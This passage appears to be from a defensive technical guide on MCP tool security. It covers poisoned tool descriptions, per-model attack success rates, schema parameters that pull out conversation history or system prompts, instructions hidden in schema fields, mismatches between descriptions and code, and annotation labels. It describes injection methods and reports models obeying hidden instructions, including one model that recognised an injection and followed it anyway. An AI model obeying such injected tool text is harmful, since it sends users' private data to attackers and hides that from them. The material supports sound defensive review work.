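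The frameworks offered no deliberate protection, and the authors found no code in any of them that inspects descriptions. Attack success rates were between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the 12 set-ups. The other three differed for mechanical reasons. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls, although the models still requested them. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, which the authors attribute to its presenting tools to the model as program code. The framework still matters for particular models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate, for example, varied by 36.5 points among the nine similar set-ups.

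Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations responsible for this software, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the LangChain framework replied that their library "is expected to be passing the information exactly as specified". The maintainers of the MCP programming library pointed to the application's review of tool calls, and deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet outside servers themselves. These positions are defensible for makers of general-purpose software, but deployers are wrong to assume that the framework has checked a description.

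### Whether newer models resist

If frameworks add so little, most of the resistance has to come from the model. The success rates in the July 2026 study differed enormously between models:

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
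| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones. The attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in only 8 of 530 runs, and the model issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description, whereas models in 2025 had hardly ever refused. But Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, Large 2. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

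A model can also have a low attack success rate because it handles tools too badly to steal the data. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the highest rates in *MCPTox* and one of the lowest in Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 study. Poor tool use may explain the difference, because *MCPTox* counted calls the model tried to make, while Shaikh and Montaruli required the agent to carry them out. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models completed their tasks without an attack, so their data can't show whether it does. They also warn that their scenarios come from published techniques, which some models may have encountered in training.

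Tests with milder wording are less reassuring. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied WebMCP, a new protocol that lets websites offer tools to agents. In one attack, a compromised script on the page added a tool described as a step to take before a legitimate action, such as sending an email. Any call to the added tool passed data from the user's task to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. On average, the agents still finished the user's task in 81% of runs, so most users would have seen nothing wrong. In a separate comparison, the tool with a neutral description received no harmful calls, which is good evidence that the wording was responsible.

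The gap between 38% and 1.5% has several possible causes, including the use of an earlier model (Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.8) and different study protocols. The type of request probably also contributed. Many of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios asked an agent to send a file of passwords to an unfamiliar address, which a well-trained model can recognise as theft. Lee and colleagues asked the agent to take one more step in a workflow, which is a routine request in legitimate tool descriptions. Attackers can also automate the search for more effective wording. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for *MCP-ITP*, which generates poisoned descriptions.

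Some newer models resist the known and obvious forms of tool poisoning very well, but there is no good evidence that they resist the plausible ones. A deployer should also check which kind of injection a model's advertised test results cover. The InjecAgent comparison suggests that resistance to instructions in web pages and documents is weak evidence of resistance to instructions in tool definitions, because different injected texts succeed in each place.

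### What seven clients check and show

The client could in principle catch what the model misses, or at least show it to the user. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven clients in November 2025. Their four poisoned tools were designed to read private files (much as in Invariant Labs' first experiment), log the use of every other tool, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script.

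| Client | Checks definitions when a tool is added | Shows the inputs of a call | Warns the user | Attacks blocked, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | No | Partly | Yes | 3, and 1 in part |
| Cline | Partly | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Continue | No | Partly | Partly | 3, and 1 in part |
| Gemini CLI | Partly | Partly | Partly | 3, and 1 in part |
| Claude Code | No | Partly | Partly | 3, and 1 in part |
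| Langflow | No | Poorly | Partly | 1, and 3 in part |
| Cursor | No | Poorly | No | 0 |

Five of the seven clients accepted any description without examining it, and the other two made only partial checks. In some clients, the user had to scroll sideways to read all of a call's inputs, so stolen data could be out of view. Some clients, including Cline and Claude Code, showed tool descriptions on a settings page but not when the agent made a call.

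Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their design can't support this. Most clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor, which did worst, ran several models under its default setting. They also credit the model's refusals, not the client's code, for blocking the file attack in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. The client still seems to make some difference, since with the same model Claude Desktop blocked that attack completely and Claude Code blocked it only in part. The comparison of what each client checks and displays is more useful than the ranking, though all these products may have changed since November 2025.

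### A test for the reviewer

The reviewer has to read each tool's description, because the framework, the model and the client can't be counted on to catch a poisoned one. The attacks above suggest looking for instructions that the tool doesn't need for its stated job, such as adding numbers or checking bank details. Invariant Labs' descriptions directed the agent to private files and to another provider's email tool, and both included instructions to hide this from the user. The paragraph in Microsoft's scenario directed the agent to a database of invoices.

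The reviewer can check whether each sentence in a description covers only the tool's own function and inputs, or also gives instructions about other tools, files or what the user is told. A sentence that covers only function and inputs passes this check, although it may still be false. Any instruction beyond that needs an explanation before anyone approves the tool, but it isn't proof of an attack, because honest providers write such instructions too. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions, it wrongly flagged nine, six of them because they mentioned another tool from the same server.

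A tool's description may direct the model to another tool because that call is a required preliminary step. Suppose a database tool's description contains the sentence "Call `list_tables` first to get the table name." Both tools come from the same server, and the reviewer can confirm in the schema that the first supplies an input the second needs. This explanation is much weaker when a provider claims that someone else's tool requires a call to its own tool first, because a provider has no authority to state what another provider's tool requires. Both the redirected emails and the extra step in WebMCP relied on such a claim, which a reviewer should reject unless the other provider's documentation confirms it.

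**"Call this tool first"** is acceptable if it means before the server's other tools, for instance to open a session, but not if it means before everything else the agent does. The description of the logging tool in Huang and colleagues' test stated that it had priority over the tools of all other servers. Cursor's agent followed the description and called the tool automatically, and the tool recorded the user's requests from then on. The deployer should decide the order in which tools from different providers run, and can put any such rule in the system prompt.

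**Advice to prefer one tool over another.** Google Cloud's advice to use its read-only query tool where possible concerns two of its own tools and makes the agent safer. Advice to prefer a tool over a competitor's is closer to advertising. Huang and colleagues give this kind of manipulation a severity score of 10 out of 50, compared with 46.5 for tool poisoning, though they acknowledge that the scores are subjective. A score of 10 seems too low when the calls contain sensitive data, because switching tools sends that data to a different recipient. A reviewer should have such advice removed or overridden. Subtler advertising, such as a claim to be the most accurate weather service, will pass the test because it describes only the tool's own function.

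**A safety warning.** A description might read, "This permanently deletes the record. Ask the user to confirm before calling." The second sentence directs what the user is told, but it should stay because it concerns this tool's own effect and gives the user more information and control. An instruction to conceal something from the user should be enough to reject the tool, whatever the stated reason. Reviewers also need to be careful with the word "security". Several *MCPTox* attacks presented stealing a key as a security check, and Trail of Bits wrote a description that cited data-protection law. A genuine warning tells the agent to be careful with this tool, and doesn't need the contents of a file or a call to another provider's tool.

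## Parameter schemas as requests for data

A tool whose description passes this test can still use its parameter schema to collect far more data than its job requires. The schema limits what the tool may receive, since software can refuse a call whose inputs don't match it. But the schema also works as a request for data, because the model reads each parameter's name and explanation and tries to supply a value that fits.

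Suppose the schema of `get_weather` had a second parameter:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "location": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "City name or zip code"
    },
    "context": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Why the user is asking"
    }
  },
  "required": ["location", "context"]
}
```

A user mentions that she is flying to New York for an appointment at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital, and asks whether to pack a coat. The model sets `location` to "New York". It will probably mention the hospital in `context`, because the schema requires a value there and the parameter's description covers this kind of information. The function on the server may use only the location, but the model never sees the function, and the hospital's name reaches the server either way.

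This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) measured how often it happens with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Under default prompts, 81–88% of tool calls included private data that the tool didn't need. With explicit privacy instructions, 36–76% still did. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may overshare less. Even so, a careless schema from an honest provider deserves about as much attention from reviewers as a malicious one. Li and Xu add that software that searches for personal data misses values like this hospital's name, which implies a diagnosis.

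### What a parameter's name can draw out

A parameter's name alone, without any explanation, can get a model to supply data. *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025) describes how the security company HiddenLayer tested a tool that adds two numbers. The tool had extra parameters that the addition never used, and the researchers varied their names. Claude Desktop filled a parameter named `conversation_history` with the conversation so far, and one named `system_prompt` with the application's entire system prompt. Other names produced a list of the tools on every connected server, the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls, and the model's reasoning.

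For a company, the record of earlier calls is probably the most serious of these leaks, because it contains whatever the other tools returned. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, a parameter for this record on the bank-details tool could have collected the results of the agent's database queries, even without a hidden paragraph in the tool's description.

These leaks look genuine, though models sometimes invent plausible text. The system prompt closely resembled versions that were already public, and the extracted reasoning resembled what Claude displayed on screen. The test covered only one client with one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pearcy gives no success rates and notes that the client's responses varied between attempts.

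Pearcy recommends that clients refuse to run tools with unused parameters. This would rarely stop a real attack, because a client can't see a remote server's code, and code that steals data does use the parameter. In Pearcy's example of theft, the code sends the parameter values to an outside address. A reviewer should ask whether the tool needs the input to do its job. For example, a tool that adds two numbers doesn't need the conversation, even if its code uses it.

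### Instructions in other parts of the schema

CyberArk's article, which Bogdanp posted to Hacker News, appeared two weeks after HiddenLayer's. Its author, Simcha Kosman, put instructions into four parts of a schema and observed the results in Cursor, without naming the model:

- **The `type` field**, which should hold a word such as "string". Cursor rejected the tool because the type was invalid.
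- **The list of required parameters.** The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor rejected the call because it contained an unknown input.
- **An invented field** called `extra`, inside a parameter. The model followed the instruction.
- **A parameter's name.** The model followed this one too.

Kosman's conclusion that no field is safe is a little too strong, since Cursor's own checks stopped two of the four attacks, and each result seems to be a single demonstration. But strict validation wouldn't stop the other two, because a parameter can have almost any name and JSON Schema validators ignore fields they don't recognise. Kosman therefore recommends approving a fixed structure for schemas and rejecting any unexpected field. A reviewer should also read the schema as the server sends it, because a client's settings screen may leave out a field like `extra`.

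Kosman noted in 2025 that the MCP specification didn't require clients to check types strictly. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) now requires clients and servers to validate schemas, so a conforming client has to detect a sentence placed in the `type` field.

Later researchers tested related attacks but don't seem to have repeated either experiment exactly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, included an "out-of-scope parameter" attack in a benchmark that runs real tools. In their example, the parameter is for the model's name, which is much less sensitive than a conversation. They found that stronger models were more vulnerable, but that finding combines all twelve of their attack types. Shaikh and Montaruli also tested poisoned schema fields, which the model reads while it fills in a call's inputs. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of HiddenLayer's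 test on the models of 2026, so we don't know how many of them would still put a whole conversation into a parameter with the right name.

### What each construct lets through

A reviewer has to read more of a schema than its explanations. The table lists what each construct can let through.

| Construct | What it can let through |
|---|---|
| Parameter name | A request for data that the tool doesn't need |
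| Parameter description | Instructions to the model, or a vague invitation such as "any relevant details" |
| Default value | Text that the model may read, or a setting that shares data unless someone changes it |
| Enumeration (a fixed list of values) | Only a choice from the list, but a choice from a list of illnesses still reveals one |
| Required parameter | Data the user never mentioned, which the model may fetch with another tool or make up |
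| Optional parameter | Data the model adds because it seems helpful |
| Free-text field | Anything the model can write |
| `additionalProperties`, when absent or true | Inputs that the schema doesn't mention |
| Nested object | The same problems one level down, where a reviewer may not look |
| Output schema | Instructions in any returned text field |

A missing `additionalProperties` setting is easy to overlook, but JSON Schema permits undeclared inputs unless a schema sets it to false. The `get_weather` schema in the Model Context Protocol specification lacks the setting, so a call with an extra input named `notes` would pass. For a tool with no inputs, the protocol recommends setting it to false, since `"type": "object"` alone accepts any object. A model has little reason to invent an input, but a sentence in a description or an error message can prompt it to. The setting also covers only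 one level, so a parameter named `options` that holds an object needs its own list of properties and its own `additionalProperties: false`.

Tools often accept free text where they need something much narrower. In another of Kosman's demonstrations, a weather tool accepts a date as plain text. The outside weather service returns a false error message with an instruction to add the contents of a private key file after the date. The model does so, and the schema allows it because a date followed by a key is still text. A `pattern` that permits only two digits, a slash and two more digits would make the second call invalid. Setting `"format": "date"` is weaker protection, because validators for JSON Schema 2020-12, the version that MCP uses, don't enforce `format` unless configured to.

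An output schema limits what a tool can return. Declaring a temperature as a number keeps instructions out of that field, but a `conditions` field declared as text can still contain them. The specification also recommends that servers repeat a structured result as plain text, for compatibility with older clients. The output schema doesn't cover this copy, so a client that validates the structured result but gives the model the plain text is passing on text it hasn't checked.

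### The schema rules of July 2026

Before the 2026-07-28 specification, the top level of an input schema could contain only `type`, `properties` and `required`. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) proposed the change that now allows any keyword from that version of JSON Schema. Model Context Protocol lists this as a minor change, but it gives reviewers more to check because a schema can now offer alternatives, such as either an `id` or a `name`, and make one rule depend on another.

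This allows stricter schemas, but a complicated schema isn't necessarily strict. McBride and Hungerford's example accepts a record's `id` or its `name` but doesn't forbid other inputs, so a call with an `id` and a page of notes is valid. Adding `additionalProperties: false` at the top level would break the tool by rejecting `id` and `name` too, because that setting doesn't recognize properties declared inside the alternatives. The `unevaluatedProperties` keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12 does recognize them.

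A schema can also use the keyword `$ref` to refer to a definition stored elsewhere. If the reference is a web address, a client that follows it automatically will fetch whatever address the provider chose, including internal pages that outsiders can't reach. The specification allows automatic fetching only as an option that is off by default, and the option should restrict which hosts the client can contact. Clients should also reject a schema that they can't validate without the unfetched definition. Reviewers have another reason to refuse external references, because whoever controls the address can change the schema without changing the tool definition that the reviewer approved.

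Complicated schemas can also overload the software that checks them. The specification recommends limiting depth, the number of subschemas or validation time, but sets no figures. Kearns (2026) explains in *MCP in production* that both sets of rules exist because attackers can supply tool schemas, so clients have to treat them as untrusted input.

These limits work only if software enforces them. Ola Hungerford, who co-wrote the proposal, tested six schemas on 24 models in *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*. Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's older one rejected a schema with alternatives at the top level. Google's interface dropped some of the permitted values and passed on only their display titles, so a model may not receive the schema that the reviewer read. When Hungerford told a model to break a schema, one hosting service let the invalid output through.

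Hungerford also found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python library for MCP correctly validates inputs against JSON Schema 2020-12 unless a developer adds a suitable validator. A reviewer can test this by sending a call that the schema forbids and seeing whether anything rejects it.

### Parameter values in headers

The July release also lets a provider mark a parameter with `x-mcp-header`. A client that calls a remote server must then put the parameter's value in a header of the web request as well as in the body. The specification's example is a database tool with a `region` parameter. The header lets a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, choose the right data centre without reading the body.

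Copying a parameter value into an HTTP header makes it easier for other systems to see and store. HTTPS encrypts headers in transit, but load balancers, proxies and logging systems that handle the decrypted request can read them. According to the original Model Context Protocol proposal, most monitoring products can extract data from headers, and Base64, which clients use to encode unusual characters, provides no confidentiality.

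The specification advises server developers not to mark passwords, keys, tokens or personal data in this way. This is only a "SHOULD NOT", and the client can't reliably check whether developers follow it, since a text parameter named `customer` might hold an account code or a person's name. The reviewer should search each schema for `x-mcp-header` and ask whether each marked value could safely appear in a log, as a region could but a patient's name couldn't. The reviewer should repeat the search after updates, because a provider can add the mark to an approved parameter. More systems would then receive the parameter's value, even though the tool's inputs would look unchanged.

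### Security guidance in 1,856 tools

Providers can also use the text of a definition to warn the model about unsafe values, but few do. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular server projects on GitHub. Only 130 tools (7.00%) had explicit security restrictions, guidance against misuse or limits on access in their main description, and 34 (1.83%) had any in their parameter descriptions. These descriptions more often gave ordinary constraints, such as a required format, and 180 tools had no informative parameter descriptions. Only 234 tools had an output schema.

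Such guidance matters most when an input reaches a sensitive operation. Shi and colleagues examined 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers and found that 43 were "taint-style", meaning that outside input could flow into something like a system command, a file path or a database query. In one affected tool, which converted web pages to another format, the schema described the `url` parameter only as "URL of the webpage to convert". The tool would also fetch pages from the server's private network.

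The researchers then tested whether warnings help. They wrote 792 malicious requests intended to make GPT-4o send dangerous inputs to vulnerable tools, and added different warnings to the tools' descriptions. They also tried a "reflection" step, in which the model reconsiders each call before it runs.

| Warning in the description | Successful attacks without reflection | Successful attacks with reflection |
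|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about taint-style vulnerabilities | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the vulnerability the researchers identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Guidance clearly reduced unsafe inputs in this test, though reflection alone reduced them more than the best warning alone. A warning about the wrong vulnerability worked better than a correct but general one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model cautious rather than from the information in the warning. A more cautious model could also refuse legitimate calls, but the test didn't measure this because it covered only malicious requests.

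Shi and colleagues assume an honest provider and a malicious request. The guidance offers no protection from a malicious provider, who would be writing it. They also put their warnings in the main description, so the test doesn't show whether the same text would work in a parameter's description.

### Making a loose schema narrow

Data minimisation means sending only the data that a task needs. A schema can enforce much of this without relying on the model's caution. Suppose the provider of the bank-details tool in Microsoft's scenario offered this schema:

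```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Supplier and bank details"
    },
    "context": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Anything that may help the check"
    },
    "options": { "type": "object" }
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "context"]
}
```

Nothing in it is malicious, but all three parameters can carry almost anything. If the service only has to confirm that a British bank account belongs to a registered company, three numbers are enough:

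```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "company_number": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"
    },
    "sort_code": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$"
    },
    "account_number": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"
    }
  },
  "required": ["company_number", "sort_code", "account_number"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
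```

If software enforces this schema, the following data can no longer leave in the inputs of a normal call:

- the summary of unpaid invoices, including amounts and due dates
- emails to or from the supplier
- the conversation, the system prompt and the results of other tools
- the contents of files, such as a private key
- any input that the schema doesn't declare

The provider still learns which supplier the company is checking, and when. An agent under an attacker's control could also disguise other data as account numbers. But the three fields hold 22 digits in total, enough for about nine characters of hidden text. Sending a 2,000-character invoice summary this way would take more than 200 calls, which would be much easier to notice than one.

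The deployer shouldn't rely on the provider to keep the schema narrow, because the provider can widen it again. It is safer for the deployer to write a small tool that gives the model only the narrow schema and passes the three numbers to the provider's tool. The deployer's tool checks every call and can fill the provider's required `context` field with a fixed phrase.

Splitting up a broad tool has a similar effect. Kearns compares a single `manage_cart` tool, which creates, edits, empties and checks out a shopping cart, with four separate tools, one for each job. The broad tool's schema has to accept the inputs for all four jobs, so an agent could send payment details with a request to empty the cart. Removing tools that an agent doesn't need also helps, because each unnecessary call sends its inputs somewhere. Kearns reports that one GitHub workflow, which only had to scan local file changes,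 called a repository search tool 342 times in a single run.

Some tools need free text, such as an email body or a search query. A length limit reduces how much data can leave in one call, but a password fits in twenty characters. Li and Xu's software intercepts each call and removes, generalises, replaces or shortens private values before the tool receives them. With a language model added to judge free-text fields, it cut unnecessary private data by 85.1–95.6% in tests with live models. Some still got through, and an agent following an attacker's instructions could paraphrase or encode what it sends. The schema can't prevent an agent from putting private data in a free-text field, so the deployer also has to limit what private data the agent can read.

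## Whether a tool does what its definition says

A tool can have a narrow schema and a description free of stray instructions, and still do something its description doesn't mention. One published tool, described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", uploads the PDF to an outside service. The description covers only the tool's own function, so it passes the test for injected instructions, but a reviewer who believed it might let staff convert confidential contracts. The provider may not have meant to deceive anyone, since "local" could describe the file and not where the conversion happens.

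A false tool definition does harm because the model and the people who approve the tool believe it. This differs from tool poisoning, where the harm comes from the model obeying instructions injected into the definition. A reviewer can often find injected instructions by reading the text alone, but finding a false statement requires comparing the text with the tool's code or behaviour.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

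The PDF tool comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026). They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, their software gathered the function that runs when a model calls it, the project's own helper functions up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether the code matched the description.

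The wording of the question put to the language model made a large difference. On 400 real tools that people also checked by hand, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether a tool's description and code were consistent. When asked to look for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The researchers combined both prompts and used a third to settle disagreements, which arose for 38% of these tools. The combination found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct. A reviewer who uses a language model to compare a description with code should ask it both to judge whether they are consistent and to look for inconsistency.

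In the full collection, the software found 1,907 mismatched tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 that could be compared. The other 2,170 had no description. The software found at least one mismatched tool on 35.00% of the servers.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Of the 400 tools checked by hand, 200 were tools the software had passed, and five of those were mismatched. The software passed about 15,000 tools, so at the same rate it would have missed nearly 400, and the real share would be about 13% of the tools compared. This correction is uncertain because it is based on only five errors. The software also read the code without running it, so it could misjudge behaviour that depends on settings or outside services.

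The 8% of servers with three or more mismatches accounted for 60% of all mismatches. If a reviewer finds one false description, the server's other tools deserve a closer look.

### Which mismatches matter for security

The researchers sorted the mismatches into seven kinds. The examples below are theirs, and the last column is a judgement about what each kind means for a reviewer.

| Kind of mismatch | Example | Importance for security |
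|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | A trading tool promises to ask for the user's approval, but submits the order directly | High if the missing function is a safeguard |
| Undeclared function | A search of local files also searches cloud storage | High if it reaches another system |
| Wrong function | A weather tool looks up exchange rates | Usually low, since the task simply fails |
| Vague description | "Process some data" | Moderate, since there is nothing to check the tool against |
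| Undeclared data leak | A tool that repeats a message also returns a secret key | High |
| Undeclared change | A tool that saves code to a file also changes the file's permissions | High |
| Undeclared use of resources | A tool that returns a document's text also leaves a copy on disk | Usually low, unless the copy is confidential |

The last three kinds, which are all side effects, made up 24.8% of the mismatches. Overclaimed function, the largest single kind at 35.4%, can also affect security. Many of these tools presumably just lack a feature that their developers meant to add. But if a description falsely says that a trading tool always asks for approval, a deployer may not add its own approval step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues don't count how many of the overclaims concern safeguards, so the share of mismatches that matters for security is unknown.

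Ordinary security scanners miss most mismatches between a tool's description and its code. Of 197 confirmed mismatches, Snyk's Agent Scan raised an alert serious enough to count on 50, and Bandit, a scanner for Python code, flagged 34. Neither was designed to compare descriptions with code, so a clean scan is little evidence that a description is accurate.

### Four labels for behaviour

MCP's annotations include four yes-or-no labels for a tool's behaviour, all with names ending in "Hint". The table gives each label's meaning, its default and the client behaviour that Model Context Protocol suggests for it.

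| Label | Meaning when true | Default | What a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | Show a warning before the call if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure if true |
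| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | Examine the output for untrusted content if true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for a tool that isn't read-only. An incorrect value for either can cause harm. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to pay an invoice and loses the connection before it gets a reply. If the agent tries again, it can pay the invoice twice. A client that relied on an incorrect `idempotentHint: true` would retry without asking anyone.

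`openWorldHint` is the hardest to check because "outside" can mean beyond the local machine or beyond the company's network, so two honest providers could label the same tool differently.

### The maintainers' debate

The protocol's maintainers disagreed about the value of these labels when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

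Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the harmless-looking `title`, and especially those that describe how a tool operates. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for the protocol's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position, stating that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

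The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. They assume the worst about an unlabelled tool: that it changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and deals with the outside world. If a client follows these defaults strictly, a label that departs from any of the four can only make it less careful, so every useful label depends on the client trusting the provider.

In practice, many clients don't follow the defaults, and for those clients an explicit warning does help. A client that normally runs tools without asking could ask before running one that its provider has labelled destructive. This is safe even with an unknown server, because a false warning only leads to an unnecessary question. Hosmer's rule would discard these warnings along with the reassurances. A better rule for a deployer is to accept any label that adds caution, but to accept one that removes caution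 only after someone has checked it.

The compromise also does not define what makes a server "trusted". Most clients treat any installed server as trusted. A company has better grounds to trust its own internal servers, because it can inspect them and hold someone responsible for them. But even their labels can be wrong through carelessness, as many of the mismatched descriptions probably were, so trusting the provider's honesty is not enough unless someone has also checked the labels.

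### Missing labels and unused labels

Many tools have no annotations to check. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 locally run servers from the official registry's npm packages and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in an earlier sample of well-known servers that Afsar had selected by hand.

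This gap of 17.3 percentage points suggests that studies of popular servers make labelling look more common than it is. Its exact size is uncertain because only 16 servers in the hand-picked sample started. A few servers can also change the average considerably, because providers tend to label all of their tools or none. In the random sample, 72 servers labelled every tool and 122 labelled none.

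Trofimov and Novikov requested the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the registry, without calling any of the tools, and found at least one of the four labels on 74.0% of them. That share falls to 52.8% without one publisher, which supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four labels on every one. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled as destructive.

Neither study checked whether the labels were true. A complete set of labels may come from a template that the provider applied to every tool, so a reviewer should compare the labels on tools that clearly differ, such as one that lists records and one that deletes them. If both have the same four values, the provider probably didn't choose them separately for each tool.

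Most software ignores the labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source products (25 applications and 16 programming libraries for agents) handle an ordinary tool call by default. Labelling a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of them. Of those 39, seven asked the user before ordinary calls regardless of the label, and 32 had no approval step.

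False annotations do the most damage in applications that use them to decide whether to ask the user before running a tool. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, doesn't ask if a tool is labelled read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and confined to a closed environment. Visual Studio Code normally asks, but not for tools labelled read-only. A provider who falsely labels a tool read-only can remove the user's chance to refuse.

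Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if applications acted on the labels. They paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of pairs required no human approval. This would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining 5.4% involve tools that the researchers considered destructive but the providers had labelled safe.

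Some of those providers may have been honest, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, whereas `destructiveHint` distinguishes deleting and overwriting from only adding. The change would also produce many more prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software had flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which someone had to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who face that many prompts may start approving them without reading them.

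### A hint and an enforced control

A hint describes a tool's expected behavior to the client, while a control blocks an action, or holds it until someone approves, even if the provider's statements are false. In the study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, one server's description was "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database", but its code ran any command it received, including ones that change data. A `readOnlyHint` would not have stopped a deletion. If the deployer had connected the tool through a read-only database account, the database would have rejected the deletion regardless of the tool's definition.

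Each label has a corresponding control that provides a stronger guarantee. To ensure that a tool destroys nothing without approval, the deployer can configure the client to require approval for every call to that tool, whatever its labels. To prevent duplicate payments, the receiving system can require a unique reference for each payment and refuse to process the same reference twice. If a local tool should never contact external systems, the deployer can block its network access. The protocol's maintainers likewise say that any guarantee against data theft should come from network controls or sandboxing.

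Even where controls exist, hints can help a deployer decide which of several hundred tools to restrict first, and a program that enforces company policy can combine hints with other information. But if a decision is safe only when a hint is true, the deployer needs a control, or at least needs to check the hint.

The maintainers are considering SEP-1913, a proposal by GitHub and OpenAI staff to add further labels for trust and sensitivity. A server could mark the data it returns as private or sensitive, and the mark would stay with the data as the agent worked. A client could then refuse to send private data to a tool that deals with outsiders. The proposal was a draft in March 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed it as one in April. The interest group discussing it can only make recommendations and has not yet decided whether labels on results belong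 in the protocol.

Reviewers therefore can't rely on these labels yet. Even if the maintainers adopt them, the servers will still write the labels, and the client's rule will fail if a server leaves private data unmarked.

### Writing the description from the code

Another approach is to discard the provider's description and write a new one from the code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. Replacing the original text removes both injected instructions and false claims.

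The system works in three stages. It first finds the function that runs when the tool is called, follows the calls from there, and uses a language model to remove code that the tool can never reach. This pruning is needed because shared code often supports features that a particular tool doesn't offer. In one spreadsheet tool, a chart function could accept style settings, but the tool never passed it any. Without pruning, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly wrote that users could customise the style.

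In the second stage, a language model drafts a summary, a list of functions and an input schema. First, the system removes all comments from the code, shortens long names to 20 characters and strips out promotional words, since a provider could use any of these to influence the model. In the third stage, the system turns the draft's claims into small tasks, runs the tool and deletes claims that fail. One claim in the draft for another spreadsheet tool was that it would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test run produced an error, so the system corrected the description.

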